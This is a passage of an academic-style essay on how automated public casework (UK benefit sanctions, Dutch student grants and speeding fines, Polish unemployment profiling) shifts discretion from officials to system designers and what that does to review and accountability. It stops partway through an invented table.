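# From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracy: Who Decides When Public Casework Is Automated

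## Officials who decide individual cases, and why their judgment matters

Public agencies that pay benefits, collect taxes and rule on immigration applications spend much of their time applying general laws to individual people. For most of the twentieth century, an official read the claim in a paper file, found the rule and wrote the decision. From the 1960s, agencies began moving this work to computers, which at first stored records and printed letters, and later calculated the answer. In many programmes, computers now also issue the decision with no official involved. Researchers in public administration and law have argued for more than twenty years over whether the official's judgment vanished, survived in a smaller form, or passed to the people who design the software.

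An ordinary British benefit decision gives an idea of how much judgment officials used before casework was automated. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age, and many claimants have to attend interviews about finding work. If a claimant misses one "for no good reason", an official can reduce the payment (a "sanction"). Parliament has not defined "good reason", but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, covers the term in its staff guide. The examples in DWP's *ADM Chapter K2* include two claimants who each missed an interview in August 2015.

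Jeremy missed his appointment because he mixed up his dates around a bank holiday and thought it was on 2 September, when he had an appointment with a different provider. Ada forgot hers. She was a single mother of three whose ex-husband had fallen behind on maintenance, and on the day of the interview she received a letter threatening to cut off her electricity. She spent the day calling the supplier and trying to borrow money from her parents. According to the department's answer, Ada had a good reason for missing her appointment, but Jeremy did not.

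The official must first decide which facts count. DWP tells staff to check the claimant's history and journal notes rather than rely on the work coach's referral, and to watch for personal problems the claimant has not disclosed. Even an undisputed fact can help or hurt a claimant. Ada's clean attendance record helped her, but Jeremy's regular attendance counted against him because he came in every second Wednesday and so should have known about this appointment.

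The official then has to interpret the vague term "good reason". The working test is what a reasonable person with the claimant's characteristics, such as age and experience, would have done in the same circumstances. *What's a 'good reason'?*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group, notes that no comprehensive test exists and that one judge's summary was "it all depends". A work coach can also temporarily lift the interview requirement, for instance after domestic violence, and a claimant with such an "easement" does not need to show good reason. If the coach should have granted an easement but did not, the official deciding on the sanction has to deal with that too.

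Discretion is room to choose between lawful outcomes in a case, or between ways of reading a rule. Formally, the choice belongs to a minister. *ADM A1*, the chapter on principles in DWP's guide, traces officials' authority to a 1943 Court of Appeal judgment that allows suitable officials to act in the minister's name. Where the legislation leaves a choice open, officials must make it reasonably and with "unbiased discretion".

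### Lipsky's theory of street-level bureaucracy

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky named these officials "street-level bureaucrats", a term researchers still use. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) defines them as public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over their cases. Lipsky argued that they make policy, rather than just sometimes bending the rules, and that the conditions of their work leave them little alternative.

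Officials who decide individual cases often have too little time for each one. Legal services lawyers formally responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for a dozen. An observer of one criminal court found that it handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Hiring more staff helps less than one would expect, because demand for public services tends to rise with supply. Lipsky compared this to adding lanes to the Long Island Expressway, which drew in more cars until the traffic was as slow as before. Because these officials cannot investigate every case on its merits, they develop shortcuts, such as sorting people into types, letting some cases go inactive, and telling some applicants more than others about how to get what they need.

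In the welfare departments that Lipsky described, detailed rules were closer to being part of the problem than a cure for it. The regulations were "encyclopedic" and kept changing, so staff could hold firmly only to the most basic conditions of eligibility and had to invoke the rest selectively. The guide that British officials use today is also long and often updated. By 9 November 2026 the index to DWP's *Advice for decision making* (2013) listed ten memos numbered for 2026, and a single chapter, on the international side of Universal Credit, ran to 124 pages. Page counts do not prove that officials apply the guide selectively, but they give a sense of how much officials would have to follow to comply fully.

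When frontline staff have too little time and too many rules, their habits add up to the policy that citizens receive. A legislature can create a benefit, but who gets it, how quickly and after how much trouble depends on how staff handle each case. In Lipsky's words, policy is "actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers".

How far this still held a generation later is debatable. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, a reassessment of Lipsky that draws mainly on research about schoolteachers and social workers, distinguishes discretion over rules, tasks and values. It finds that after some 25 years of reforms that increased managers' control over professionals, these workers' capacity to make their own rules had become much less influential. Frontline judgment can therefore shrink without any software, so finding less of it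 in a computerised office does not by itself show that the computer was the cause.

### The case for and against discretion

The argument for letting officials use their judgment is that legislators cannot foresee every case their rules will cover. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes a choice between rules, which have clear definitions and consequences, and standards, which leave the decision maker room to respond to circumstances. Citizens expect the same treatment as their neighbours, but they also expect someone to notice when their own situation is different. Officials can meet one of these expectations more fully only by meeting the other less.

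One of Lipsky's examples shows officials using discretion to help the people they serve. For years, the Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former American soldiers, was not supposed to treat outpatients, except to provide services such as blood tests to people about to be admitted. Doctors appear to have used that exception to treat patients who needed care but did not need to stay in hospital. When the agency permitted outpatient treatment, the pre-admission list at one hospital dropped from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 people transferred directly to the new programme.

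In Boston, housing staff used the same discretion to get around a new rule. In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, the city's housing authority decided that staff would no longer choose where to place applicants. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused would go to the bottom of the list. Many staff objected, particularly out of concern for their traditional clientele of elderly, poor white tenants. They interpreted the exceptions generously, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and found some files but not others, and the integration plan failed.

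Before computers arrived in the mid-1960s, officials decided who deserved a Dutch student grant and how large it should be. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that a girl could receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Yet officials also estimated a fair income for shopkeeper parents without proper accounts, and phoned students to ask how they were doing. The same discretion allowed both the kindness and the arbitrariness, and it is hard to see how the ministry could have kept only the kindness.

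These stories show that favouritism happens, but not how often. Lipsky does cite one measurement, from a study of Chicago emergency rooms in which Black patients waited about three minutes longer than white patients. The gap was mostly among patients with minor complaints at busy times. His more important point is that officials short of time have to sort people somehow, and the prejudices of the surrounding society provide ready-made categories. The results can then seem to confirm those prejudices. Police who watch young Black people more closely arrest more of them, and take the arrests as proof that they were right to watch.

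A program cannot look out of the window and notice something relevant to a case, as an official can, but governments had reasons to turn to software. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. Green also lists systems in welfare, policing, education and criminal justice that have high error rates or are biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. Consistency helps only if the rule is decent, because a program applies a bad rule to everybody. Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles, published between 1998 and January 2017, on software that influences or replaces officials' discretion. They suggest that such software can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

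It is also hard to write a rule that removes the need for judgment. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, recommends a checklist of reasons that work coaches must go through before they refer or impose a sanction, the kind of decision that went against Jeremy but not Ada. The list would include an open category for any other situation the official considers reasonable. This category would protect people whose reasons are not listed, but it would also leave the official to decide what is reasonable.

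### The agencies and the kinds of automation at issue

Lipsky's category includes teachers, police officers, judges and health workers as well as welfare clerks. The argument about automation concerns a narrower group, the large executive agencies that handle thousands of individual cases under a legal framework, which Bovens and Zouridis call "decision-making factories". They leave open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) write about tax, pensions and social security agencies. They make no claims about police, social work, schools or courts, though they see some of the same trends there.

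It makes sense to distinguish officials who decide tax and benefit cases from nurses and teachers. A nurse or teacher makes many small choices in the course of a continuing relationship, and few of them are rulings under a statute. A tax assessment ends in a figure, and a benefit claim in a yes or no and an amount. The agency must be able to trace these results back to legal provisions, which programmers can translate into code. Managers have a reason to pay for this work because the agencies handle so many cases. The Dutch tax authorities, for example, receive about 11 million returns a year. Immigration casework is similar, since officials decide applications in bulk under detailed rules. Bovens and Zouridis traced a three-stage movement away from the street level in agencies of this kind.

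Casework can be partly or fully automated. With decision support, software recommends an outcome or produces a score, but an official formally decides. With full automation, the software issues the decision and no official takes part in the individual case. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis, writing on AI and discretion in public decisions, count a system as a recommender system when the official is free to deviate from its suggestion. The label is therefore accurate only if officials have that freedom in practice, which has to be checked in each office. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *AutAD Due Process New Problems New Solutions*, argues that the traditional legal division of administrative acts into binding and discretionary ones no longer suffices, and proposes sorting decisions into human, automated and hybrid.

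Programs also differ in how they reach an answer. Many apply fixed rules, such as ending an award if the claimant lives with a partner who earns more than a certain amount. These rules are written down, so anyone with access to them can check whether they match the statute. Other programs calculate a statistical score. Analysts look in past cases for features that went with an outcome, such as fraud or neglect, and use them to estimate how likely that outcome is in a new case. A high score means that the case resembles earlier ones that turned out badly, which is not a finding about this claimant. If officials used to watch one group more closely than others, the records behind the score will reflect it. American courts use such scores before trial, and some child protection services use them to choose which families to investigate. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, describes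 administrative agencies also adopting data-driven risk models for commonplace decisions.

Language models generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing, so they can process a file of letters and notes that a fixed rule could not. They can return a summary, a draft decision or a suggested reading of a phrase like "good reason". Nobody has written down the rule that connects the file to the answer, and a small change in wording can change the result. Any of the three techniques can support an official's decision or run without an official.

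### Two places for human review

Agencies supervised street-level bureaucrats in part by checking decisions before they went out. A superior had to sign the decision, or a specialist had to review it. Bovens and Zouridis recount that Dutch municipal social services used to submit welfare workers' decisions to a member of the legal staff, who reviewed their lawfulness. In the British sanction procedure, the work coach refers the case to a decision maker, who rules on it after giving the claimant time to explain. The claimant normally has five working days to reply by post, and longer if, say, they are in hospital. DWP asks the decision maker for an "independent and impartial decision", though it also notes in its chapter on principles that the decision maker "is not an independent officer".

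When governments promise a "human in the loop" of an automated system, they usually mean that a person will check decisions in individual cases. Green uses "human oversight" in the same sense, to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

The other check comes after the citizen objects. Dutch administrative law makes an objection procedure compulsory, and the citizen can then go to court. In Britain, a claimant who produces new evidence after a sanction can ask for a reconsideration and later appeal to a tribunal. A check before a decision is issued can in principle reach every case, though the person doing it is likely to be as short of time as their colleagues. An objection brings one case to someone's full attention, but only if the citizen understands that something went wrong and has the energy to object.

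Both checks made sense in an office that worked from paper files. The reviewer had the same papers and statute as the first official, could ask that official what had happened, and could reach a different conclusion. In another of the department's illustrations, Sandy claims Universal Credit as a single person. An official later determines that Sandy and a partner in full-time work are living together as a married couple, and the award stops. Sandy can appeal only against the end of the award, not against the determination about the relationship, but this limit matters little because DWP accepts that a claimant may in practice want to dispute one component of the decision.

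Ferrari Zumbini finds that agencies increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design the algorithm. Suppose that the determination in Sandy's case came from a match between two databases, and that a project team had decided years earlier which records would count as evidence of a couple. The official who takes up Sandy's objection may be able to correct the result but not change the matching process or help the next person it affects. Or suppose that Ada's agency had turned "good reason" into a menu of accepted reasons, with no entry for a day spent trying to keep the electricity on. The official who checks her case before it goes out may see only "no accepted reason recorded". Review of this sort can become nominal, meaning that it exists in the procedure but has little or no chance of changing the outcome. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*,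 compares a fully automated welfare decision with a semi-automated licensing procedure and warns that algorithmic processes may erode the right to be heard, the right to adequate reasons and meaningful human oversight.

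## The three stages: street level, screen level and system level

Bovens and Zouridis followed two Dutch agencies, one that awarded student grants and one that collected traffic fines. At first, officials decided every case, but by the late 1990s they decided almost none. Their 2002 article describes this change in three stages. It takes the first, street-level bureaucracy, from Lipsky and adds two more. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials handle cases through software that structures or proposes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases, and the staff mainly build, link and maintain it.

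### Student grants

The Dutch education ministry long regarded a scholarship as a favour more than a right. Officials at the State Student Grants Department had to establish that an applicant was gifted and poor, and then set the amount. The applicants were more or less the same people each year, so most officials knew them. Officials could also ask a dean how a student was getting on.

In the mid-1960s the ministry began to mechanise this work, using computers to store information about students and print the officers' decisions. Even this clerical help could affect who got a grant. Bovens and Zouridis argue that automating one step of a process forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it. Before a computer can print decision letters, someone has to write templates for them. The templates need categories of case, each with a standard outcome, so officers have to assess each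 application in a way that assigns it to a category. A standard assessment uses a known set of facts, so the office can also standardise which facts it collects.

An official used to estimate the income of the shopkeeper parents without proper accounts. A template with a space for parental income would need a figure. To get comparable figures, the office would need one method for all its officials and a form with questions that every shopkeeper could answer. There would be no place to record anything else the official learned by telephone, so officials could lose their discretion without anyone deciding to abolish it.

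The ministry was also opening the grants to more students, and the growing number of applications gave it another reason to standardise. By the early 1980s the allocating officers could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button".

In 1986, a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment rules in great detail. The ministry's student finance directorate became an independent agency, the Informatiseringsbank, and form processors replaced the allocating officers. They typed in students' answers from the forms, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person assessed the application only if the student objected, and the agency kept a few officials of the old kind in its Objection and Appeals Department to do this. Bovens and Zouridis describe the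 Act as formal confirmation of a change that had already happened. In 1984, someone reading only the legal rules would still have concluded that an official decided each case.

Around 1996 the agency reorganised again, because many students were complaining and employees found the work little better than a conveyor belt. It also ran different schemes on separate computer systems, and the same person could appear in several of them at once. Under the new name Informatiebeheergroep, the agency let students enter their own data by floppy disk, modem or the internet, so it needed fewer and fewer people to process forms. It also connected its system to those of other public bodies, taking income data from the tax authorities and personal data from municipalities. An agency called DUO now handles student finance, and *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026* (Lokin, 2026) lists it among the large agencies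 whose systems make very many decisions fully automatically.

### Speeding fines

Until 1990, traffic offences in the Netherlands fell under criminal law, and up to three officials could handle a speeding case, each with room for judgment. The police officer who stopped the car might give a warning or write a ticket, depending on the impression the driver made. The ticket was formally an offer to drop the matter in return for payment. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could make another, usually higher, offer or let the driver off. After that, the case could go to a judge, who almost always imposed a fine. The officials could consider all the circumstances, including why the driver was speeding, whether it was a first offence and whether anyone had been in danger.

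The police, the prosecutors and the payment office began computerising their records of fines at the end of the 1970s, but people went on making the judgments for about another decade. Computerising records evidently does not reduce discretion at the same speed everywhere. One possible reason is that the fines passed between separate organisations, each with its own legal task, while a single ministry department ran the student grants.

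The government's more pressing reason to change the system was that it collected fines badly. According to van der Hulst's *De inningspraktijk bij verkeersboetes, rijp voor verandering*, more than 80 percent of offenders ignored the summons to appear in court and then did not pay the fine either. Offenders could avoid paying by doing nothing. The 1990 Act moved minor traffic offences into administrative law and reversed this. The fine became an order to pay, at a fixed rate for each offence, and it stood unless the citizen appealed. De Wilde and Nauta (2025) explain in *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* that the authorities could now also fine a vehicle's registered keeper when they did not know who had been driving. They no longer had to stop the car, so a photograph of the number plate was enough.

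The government drafted the Act with a computer in mind. Its explanatory memorandum describes staff entering the offence and the vehicle into an automated system, which would generate and send the decision. By the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote, roadside cameras recorded most ordinary speeding offences, and police administrative staff entered the data. The central collection agency (CJIB) turned the files into fines without human intervention. Its employees checked addresses and dealt with payments the computer could not process, but made no legal assessments. At first the agency did not want the public to contact it, and left its telephone number off the penalty notice.

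A driver caught at 15 kilometres an hour over the limit now owed the fixed amount whatever the circumstances. Bovens and Zouridis write, for example, that under the old system a prosecutor who was convinced that a traffic sign had been missing could reduce the fine, but that after 1990 the law did not permit it.

That overstates the change. De Wilde and Nauta find in the original explanatory memorandum that prosecutors and judges can reduce a fine because of the circumstances of the offence or the person, and report that reductions on appeal are fairly common. Van der Hulst notes that the police may not depart from the fixed amount, but also sees some room for reduction in special circumstances. The room for judgment had shrunk, and what was left had moved to the end of the procedure, where a citizen had to ask for it.

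In 2023, people appealed to the prosecutor against just over 6 percent of fines, and about a third of those appeals ended with the fine annulled. The authorities issued nearly eight million fines in 2024. At the 2023 rates, that would mean some 480,000 appeals a year and perhaps 160,000 annulments. Not all of the annulled fines would be mistakes in the usual sense. For example, a prosecutor has to annul the fine if a rental company shows who had hired the car. Still, that is a lot of fines to issue and then withdraw, and nobody knows how many of the other 94 percent would also have been annulled on appeal.

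### How the three stages differ

Bovens and Zouridis compare the role of technology at the three stages. At street level, technology has a supporting role and mainly registers data, while people are fully involved in individual cases. At screen level, it has a leading role. Software assesses the cases and moves them along a "virtual assembly line", and people are only partly involved. At system level, technology is decisive. It carries out and controls the whole process, including communication with the outside world, with no human involvement in individual cases.

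The stages also differ in the staff they mainly depend on, who are case managers at street level, production managers at screen level and system designers at system level. The law changes from open rules that give officials ample discretion, to detailed rules that leave them little, to detailed rules that leave them none. At system level, the boundaries between agencies also loosen. Agencies that used to apply separate laws exchange data about citizens, and a single system may combine several of those laws.

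"None" applies to routine cases. Bovens and Zouridis expected a system-level agency to keep three groups of staff. The first is the system designers, broadly defined to include legislative specialists, legal policy staff and system managers. The second is the managers and others who control the production process. The third is the "interfaces" between the system and the public, such as information officers, help desk staff, and the lawyers who handle complaints and objections. Help desk staff can explain a decision, but a citizen who wants a different one needs the lawyers, who look at a case only after someone has complained.

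The border between screen level and system level is less clear in the two cases than in the comparison. After 1986 the student grants computer decided applications without any official, which already counts as full automation. Bovens and Zouridis still place the agency at screen level in that period, apparently because so many of its staff typed in forms. In 2002 they called the CJIB "a supreme example of the screen-level bureaucracy", though one on its way to the next stage. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) called it a typical system-level bureaucracy in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat*. The work inside the agency had changed, but in both years camera fines went out without a lawyer or official weighing up the driver's case. For citizens, the bigger change came earlier, when the last official who could overrule the computer lost that power. In student grants,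 that happened between the early 1980s and 1986.

### Conditions that favour the change

Bovens and Zouridis expect this change where the law consists of conditional rules ("if these facts hold, this follows"), not in every agency. Programmers can turn conditional rules into decision trees. A goal-oriented rule is much harder to program because it only lists the interests an official must weigh. They also expect the change to be easier in a legal culture that values certainty and formal equality, since legislators there tend to write out the criteria and exceptions in detail.

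A rule can take an if-then form and still be hard to program. The British sanction for missed interviews has this form, but its condition depends on the undefined term "good reason". To code it, a programmer would have to either define the term or have a person decide whether it applies.

Whether casework is automated depends on how it is organised as well as on the law. Automation pays when many employees do similar work on large numbers of cases for one central body that can spread the cost of a system. If the same officials worked in many independent agencies, there would be much less pressure to build one. Tessec was a program developed in the 1980s to support decisions on Dutch social assistance, which municipalities administered. According to Svensson, several studies showed that it could improve those decisions, but the municipalities did not adopt it and its development stopped. This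 fits the pattern, although the municipalities may have had other reasons to refuse.

According to Bovens and Zouridis, even a large agency automates its casework only if legal experts and system designers form a dominant coalition, backed by managers who want efficiency. The first system then creates pressure to centralise the organisation, make the law more detailed and standardise the work, and these changes make the next system easier to justify. The student grants office had gone through this cycle for about twenty years before Parliament passed the 1986 Act.

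### Less arbitrariness, and two new problems

Bovens and Zouridis judge the result against the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1944 warning that the welfare state, with its window clerks and their discretionary powers, would lead to serfdom. By that standard the change is an improvement, because the official's likes and dislikes no longer affect a grant or a fine. Bovens and Zouridis call the system-level bureaucracy the high point of "legal rational authority", the sociologist Max Weber's term for power that rests on rules instead of persons.

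Bovens and Zouridis had some evidence that decisions also became more accurate. They cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), *Expert system support and juridical quality*, which found that the legal quality of decisions rises strongly when an expert system (a program that applies coded rules to the facts of a case) fully supports them. Most of the errors in that study occurred where the program covered only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily for the rest. From this result, Bovens and Zouridis suggest in a note that the screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three arrangements. One study is limited support for that ranking, but it counts against any plan that relies on officials to handle the parts of a decision that a program doesn't cover.

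They also conclude that system designers now decide which definitions to use, what vague terms mean and which processes to connect, and in this respect are the successors of the street-level bureaucrats. The clearest example is student finance, where the designers built their interpretation of the travel expense rules into the algorithm and an administrative court later rejected that interpretation. Because it was part of the algorithm, it applied to every student whose expenses went through the system, whereas an official's misreading would have affected only that official's own cases.

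Links between databases raise the same question. If the grants office takes its income data from the tax authorities, it is efficient for both to use the same definition of income. But changing the definition also changes who gets a grant, which is a political matter even if a project team treats it as a technical one. Bovens and Zouridis see designers' discretion mainly as a problem of democratic control, because designers in effect draft general rules. Politicians had approved the new regulations and paid for the computers, but they never explicitly debated whether they wanted this kind of agency. Lokin considers the problem even more pressing now, and still asks how programmers justify their choices and whether anyone at the right level approves them.

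The remaining problem is rigidity, because even a program that applies the law perfectly leaves out every fact that nobody thought to include. Bovens and Zouridis call this a new form of arbitrariness, one that comes from treating different cases alike rather than from officials' partiality. Their remedies include hardship clauses, which are legal powers to depart from a rule when applying it would be plainly unjust.

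The collection of traffic fines later showed how much harm rigidity can do. If someone does not pay on time, the fine goes up by half, and if it remains unpaid the new amount doubles, so that a fine of 100 euros becomes 300 before other costs. The law applies these increases automatically, whatever the person earns. At the end of the process, a prosecutor can ask a judge for permission to detain the debtor until he or she pays. Van der Hulst points out that in many of these cases the debtor was unable rather than unwilling to pay. Judges became more reluctant to give permission, and in 2015 the Dutch National Ombudsman concluded that the detention practice did not sufficiently respect human rights.

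Since 2015 the CJIB has offered payment plans to everyone, now for amounts of 75 euros or more, and de Wilde and Nauta report that for years nobody has spent time in detention over these fines. They note that this attention to the individual debtor was not part of the original thinking behind the Act. The worst remaining situations involve people the agency cannot reach. So one of the two agencies in the model has brought back some individual treatment, though in collecting fines and not in deciding to impose them.

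### How far two Dutch cases can carry the claim

Both cases come from Zouridis's doctoral research, which ran from May 1995 to September 2000, according to Tilburg University. The evidence therefore comes from one country and one researcher, and ends before most citizens dealt with government online. The last stage was also partly a forecast in 2002, because the new student grants system was still in development and Bovens and Zouridis described both agencies as "gradually changing" into system-level bureaucracies. Their evidence is stronger for the decline in officials' use of judgment than for the kind of agency that follows. Later research has filled some of this gap. Van Eck and colleagues describe Dutch child benefit and income tax as working in the same way.

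Studying two agencies that both met the conditions can show how the change happens, but not that the conditions caused it. That would take a comparison with agencies that lacked some of the conditions, or that had them all and kept their caseworkers. Bovens and Zouridis do cite other researchers who saw similar changes in executive legal agencies, large bureaucracies and a statistical office. They also acknowledge that they start from the legal tradition of continental Europe, where law is above all a set of general rules laid down by a legislature. They describe the British common law tradition as more reluctant to spell out relations between citizens and public authorities. But British benefit law is full of detailed rules, so the difference may matter less in this field than in others.

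The fines case is also weak evidence about what would happen if difficult cases were automated, because legislators chose the offences for their simplicity. The committee that advises on which offences belong under the Act looks for ones that are ethically neutral, that officials can establish objectively, and that have caused no injury or damage. More serious traffic offences stayed in criminal law, where a prosecutor or judge still considers the individual.

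The two cases also differ in who gained the power that officials lost. In student grants, designers decided what the rules on travel expenses meant until a court stopped them. In traffic fines, politicians set the amounts, which are listed in an annex to the Act. De Wilde and Nauta calculate that the fines have risen by more than 220 percent since 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 70 percent. Governments raised the fines several times to close budget gaps. Parliament has pressed for lower fines, but the government has not reduced them, because it would lose the revenue.

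## Turning a statute into a decision rule, and who makes the choices

Before a computer can decide cases under a law, someone has to turn the law's text into code. In Dutch student finance, the designers built in a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected. Some legal scholars think that no designer, however careful, can simply copy a law into code, and that every program that applies a law contains decisions the legislature never made.

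### Copying a law and translating it

Computer scientists in the 1980s were optimistic about copying statutes into code. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues observed that much statute law consists of definitions. The 1981 Act, for instance, makes a child born in the UK a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there, and a programmer can write that almost word for word as a logical rule. A 2022 review by COHUBICOL, also titled *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, describes the result as a proof of concept for parts of the Act. Nationality law also suited the method unusually well. Researchers who tried it on supplementary benefit, a British means-tested payment of the time, concluded that it generally gives only a first approximation to a practical system.

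Kowalski and Sergot (1985), in *Computer Representation of the Law*, asked how anyone could be sure that a program represented the law accurately. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, recommended giving the program the same structure as the law. One section of an Act may become several rules in the program, but no rule may merge several sections. A lawyer can then compare each rule with the section it came from, and when the legislature amends a section, the programmer knows which rules to change.

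A program built like this still contains choices. Bench-Capon and Coenen use the example of a law under which a person qualifies if he is "Q or R and S". Suppose a benefit goes to anyone who is a carer or over 60 and lives alone. A carer of 40 who lives with her mother qualifies if "lives alone" applies only to the over-60s, but not if it applies to carers as well. Officials could leave the question until such a carer applied, but a programmer has to settle it beforehand. Bench-Capon and Coenen accept this. For them, a faithful program shows clearly how its designers resolved each ambiguity, so that a lawyer can find and check their choices.

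Their evidence that this works came from one project, in which three developers, two of them new to legal systems, produced a pilot in six person-months. They conceded that a single case proves nothing. Work on the idea has continued. *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) describes a computer language that resembles ordinary English and can express notions such as permission and obligation.

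The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt doubts that code can ever be faithful to a written rule. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), she sees coding as translation between two languages that do not match, so something always changes. She suggests comparing the written rule with the code to see what was "lost in translation". She also questions whether removing ambiguity is an improvement, because an agency finds it harder to respond to the circumstances of a case once a program has fixed one reading of a rule.

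How much is lost when a programmer makes the choice probably depends on the rule. Little is lost if a programmer settles the question about carers and records the answer, because the legislature can see it and correct it. More would be lost with the "good reason" test in British sanctions, because any list of reasons written in advance would leave out somebody in Ada's position.

Agencies also don't always keep their programs in a form anyone can check. Zouridis and colleagues studied the Dutch child benefit and income tax systems and found that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, because staff had been adding to it for years. Denmark has tried to solve the problem by having legislators simplify rules and define terms precisely, so that programmers have less to interpret. This brings the choices before parliament, but it also makes the law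 more rigid.

### Poland's points system for the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, local employment offices in Poland used a formula to sort unemployed people into three groups. The Panoptykon Foundation, a campaign group, won access to the formula in court, so the Polish case shows unusually clearly how designers make the choices a law leaves open. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the formula with the law behind it, and drew on internal ministry reports and interviews with twelve people who had worked on the software or the legislation.

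When the labour ministry began this work in 2012, Poland had more than two million unemployed people and little money to help them. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent had received any active help, such as training or subsidised work. About 90 percent of unemployed people belonged to groups with legal priority for this help, so in practice caseworkers chose who got it. The ministry could not tell them how to choose, because the employment offices had belonged to local government since 2000. Instead, it proposed legislation and built the offices' software.

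Parliament created three "profiles of assistance". People in profile I, supposedly the easiest to employ, mainly got help finding vacancies. People in profile II could apply for the full range of training, subsidised jobs and money to start a business, but could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. People in profile III had no right to the regular programmes, and the special ones intended for them hardly existed, but they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that 300,000 to 400,000 people a year may have been in profile III.

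The statute gave almost no guidance on who belonged where, requiring only that an office choose help "appropriate" to the person's "needs". The minister's regulation added 15 factors under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it. Some were simple facts, such as age and sex, but others were as vague as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements". The regulation gave none of them a weight, so offices had to weigh them case by case. This was the kind of goal-oriented rule that Bovens and Zouridis considered hard to program.

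The ministry programmed it anyway, by turning it into arithmetic. The software used 24 questions. It took the answers to eight of them from the office's records, and for the other 16 a caseworker interviewed the person and picked answers from fixed lists. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who were supposedly harder to employ. The program added the points into two sums, one for distance (D) and one for readiness (R), and multiplied them by coefficients (a and b). In simplified form:

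score = a × D + b × R

The program compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile. Formally this was decision support, since caseworkers could choose another profile if they gave a reason, but few did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a simpler calculation, with one total out of 155 points, in which profile II began above 22 and profile III above 59.

### What the formula added to the law

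One of the 15 factors was a person's "reasons for registering" with the office. The regulation used the plural, but the software accepted only one main reason. Help finding work scored 0 points, unemployment benefit 2, health insurance 4, social assistance 5 and a pre-retirement benefit 8. Unemployed people had a right to register to get health insurance, the only form of social protection open to all of them, but the formula treated doing so as a sign that they were hard to employ.

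Another question asked what people were able to do to improve their chances. Anyone who was "not prepared to do anything" got 8 points. Under the ministry's handbook, every other answer counted as a sign of a good attitude, including working without a contract. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that Polish labour law requires a written contract, or at least written confirmation of the terms. Other approved answers included moving house and working abroad, though the law required neither of unemployed people.

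The lists were also incomplete. During the pilot, people said they could not find work because they had no contacts, were homeless, had a criminal record or were unattractive, but none of these reasons was among the 23 options on the list of obstacles. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, found that the designers had dropped the option "other", probably because the software could not process it. In their 2019 survey of staff in 190 offices, 61 percent said that at least half of their interviews involved situations the lists did not cover.

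The high points given to some answers are hard to explain. Speaking no foreign language counted 7 points against a person, while being out of work for one to two years counted only 2. Women got one point more than men. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues traced much of the scoring to Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how closely the answers on a scale are related. The tool's designers kept changing the points until the readiness scale rose from 0.395 to above 0.7, the usual standard for a reliable scale. The distance scale was still below 0.6 in December 2014, but the ministry cited satisfactory reliability as evidence that the tool was scientific.

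But a high alpha would not have shown that the score had anything to do with finding work. Most countries that profile the unemployed estimate how likely a person is to stay out of work for a certain time, and they can later compare that estimate with what happened. The Polish tool was supposed to measure "employment potential", an inner quality that nobody could observe. Its designers never properly tested whether it did, but they were reassured that employment office staff had not objected in large numbers.

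### The shares the ministry wanted

The most important choice, how many people to put in each profile, was not in the law. Before doing any analysis, the ministry decided that 60 percent of unemployed people should be in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. The justification given in an internal report was "practical, economic and strategic considerations". The team then tried versions of the formula on data from the pilot until the groups were about the size the ministry had chosen. Neither parliament nor the public knew. In 2015, after the law had been in force for months, the ministry quietly changed the target to 70 percent in profile II and 15 percent in each of the others.

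An invented example shows what such a change does. An office has 20 unemployed people. The coefficients are 1 for distance and 2 for readiness. Profile II begins above 20 points and profile III above 60. Four people are in profile I, twelve in profile II and four in profile III, which is exactly a 20–60–20 percent split. The ministry then moves the cut-offs to 18 and 63.

| Invented person | Distance points | Readiness points | Score | Cut-offs at 20 and 60 | Cut-offs at 18 and 63 |
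|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasz | 9 | 5 | 9 + 2 × 5 = 19 | Profile I | Profile II |
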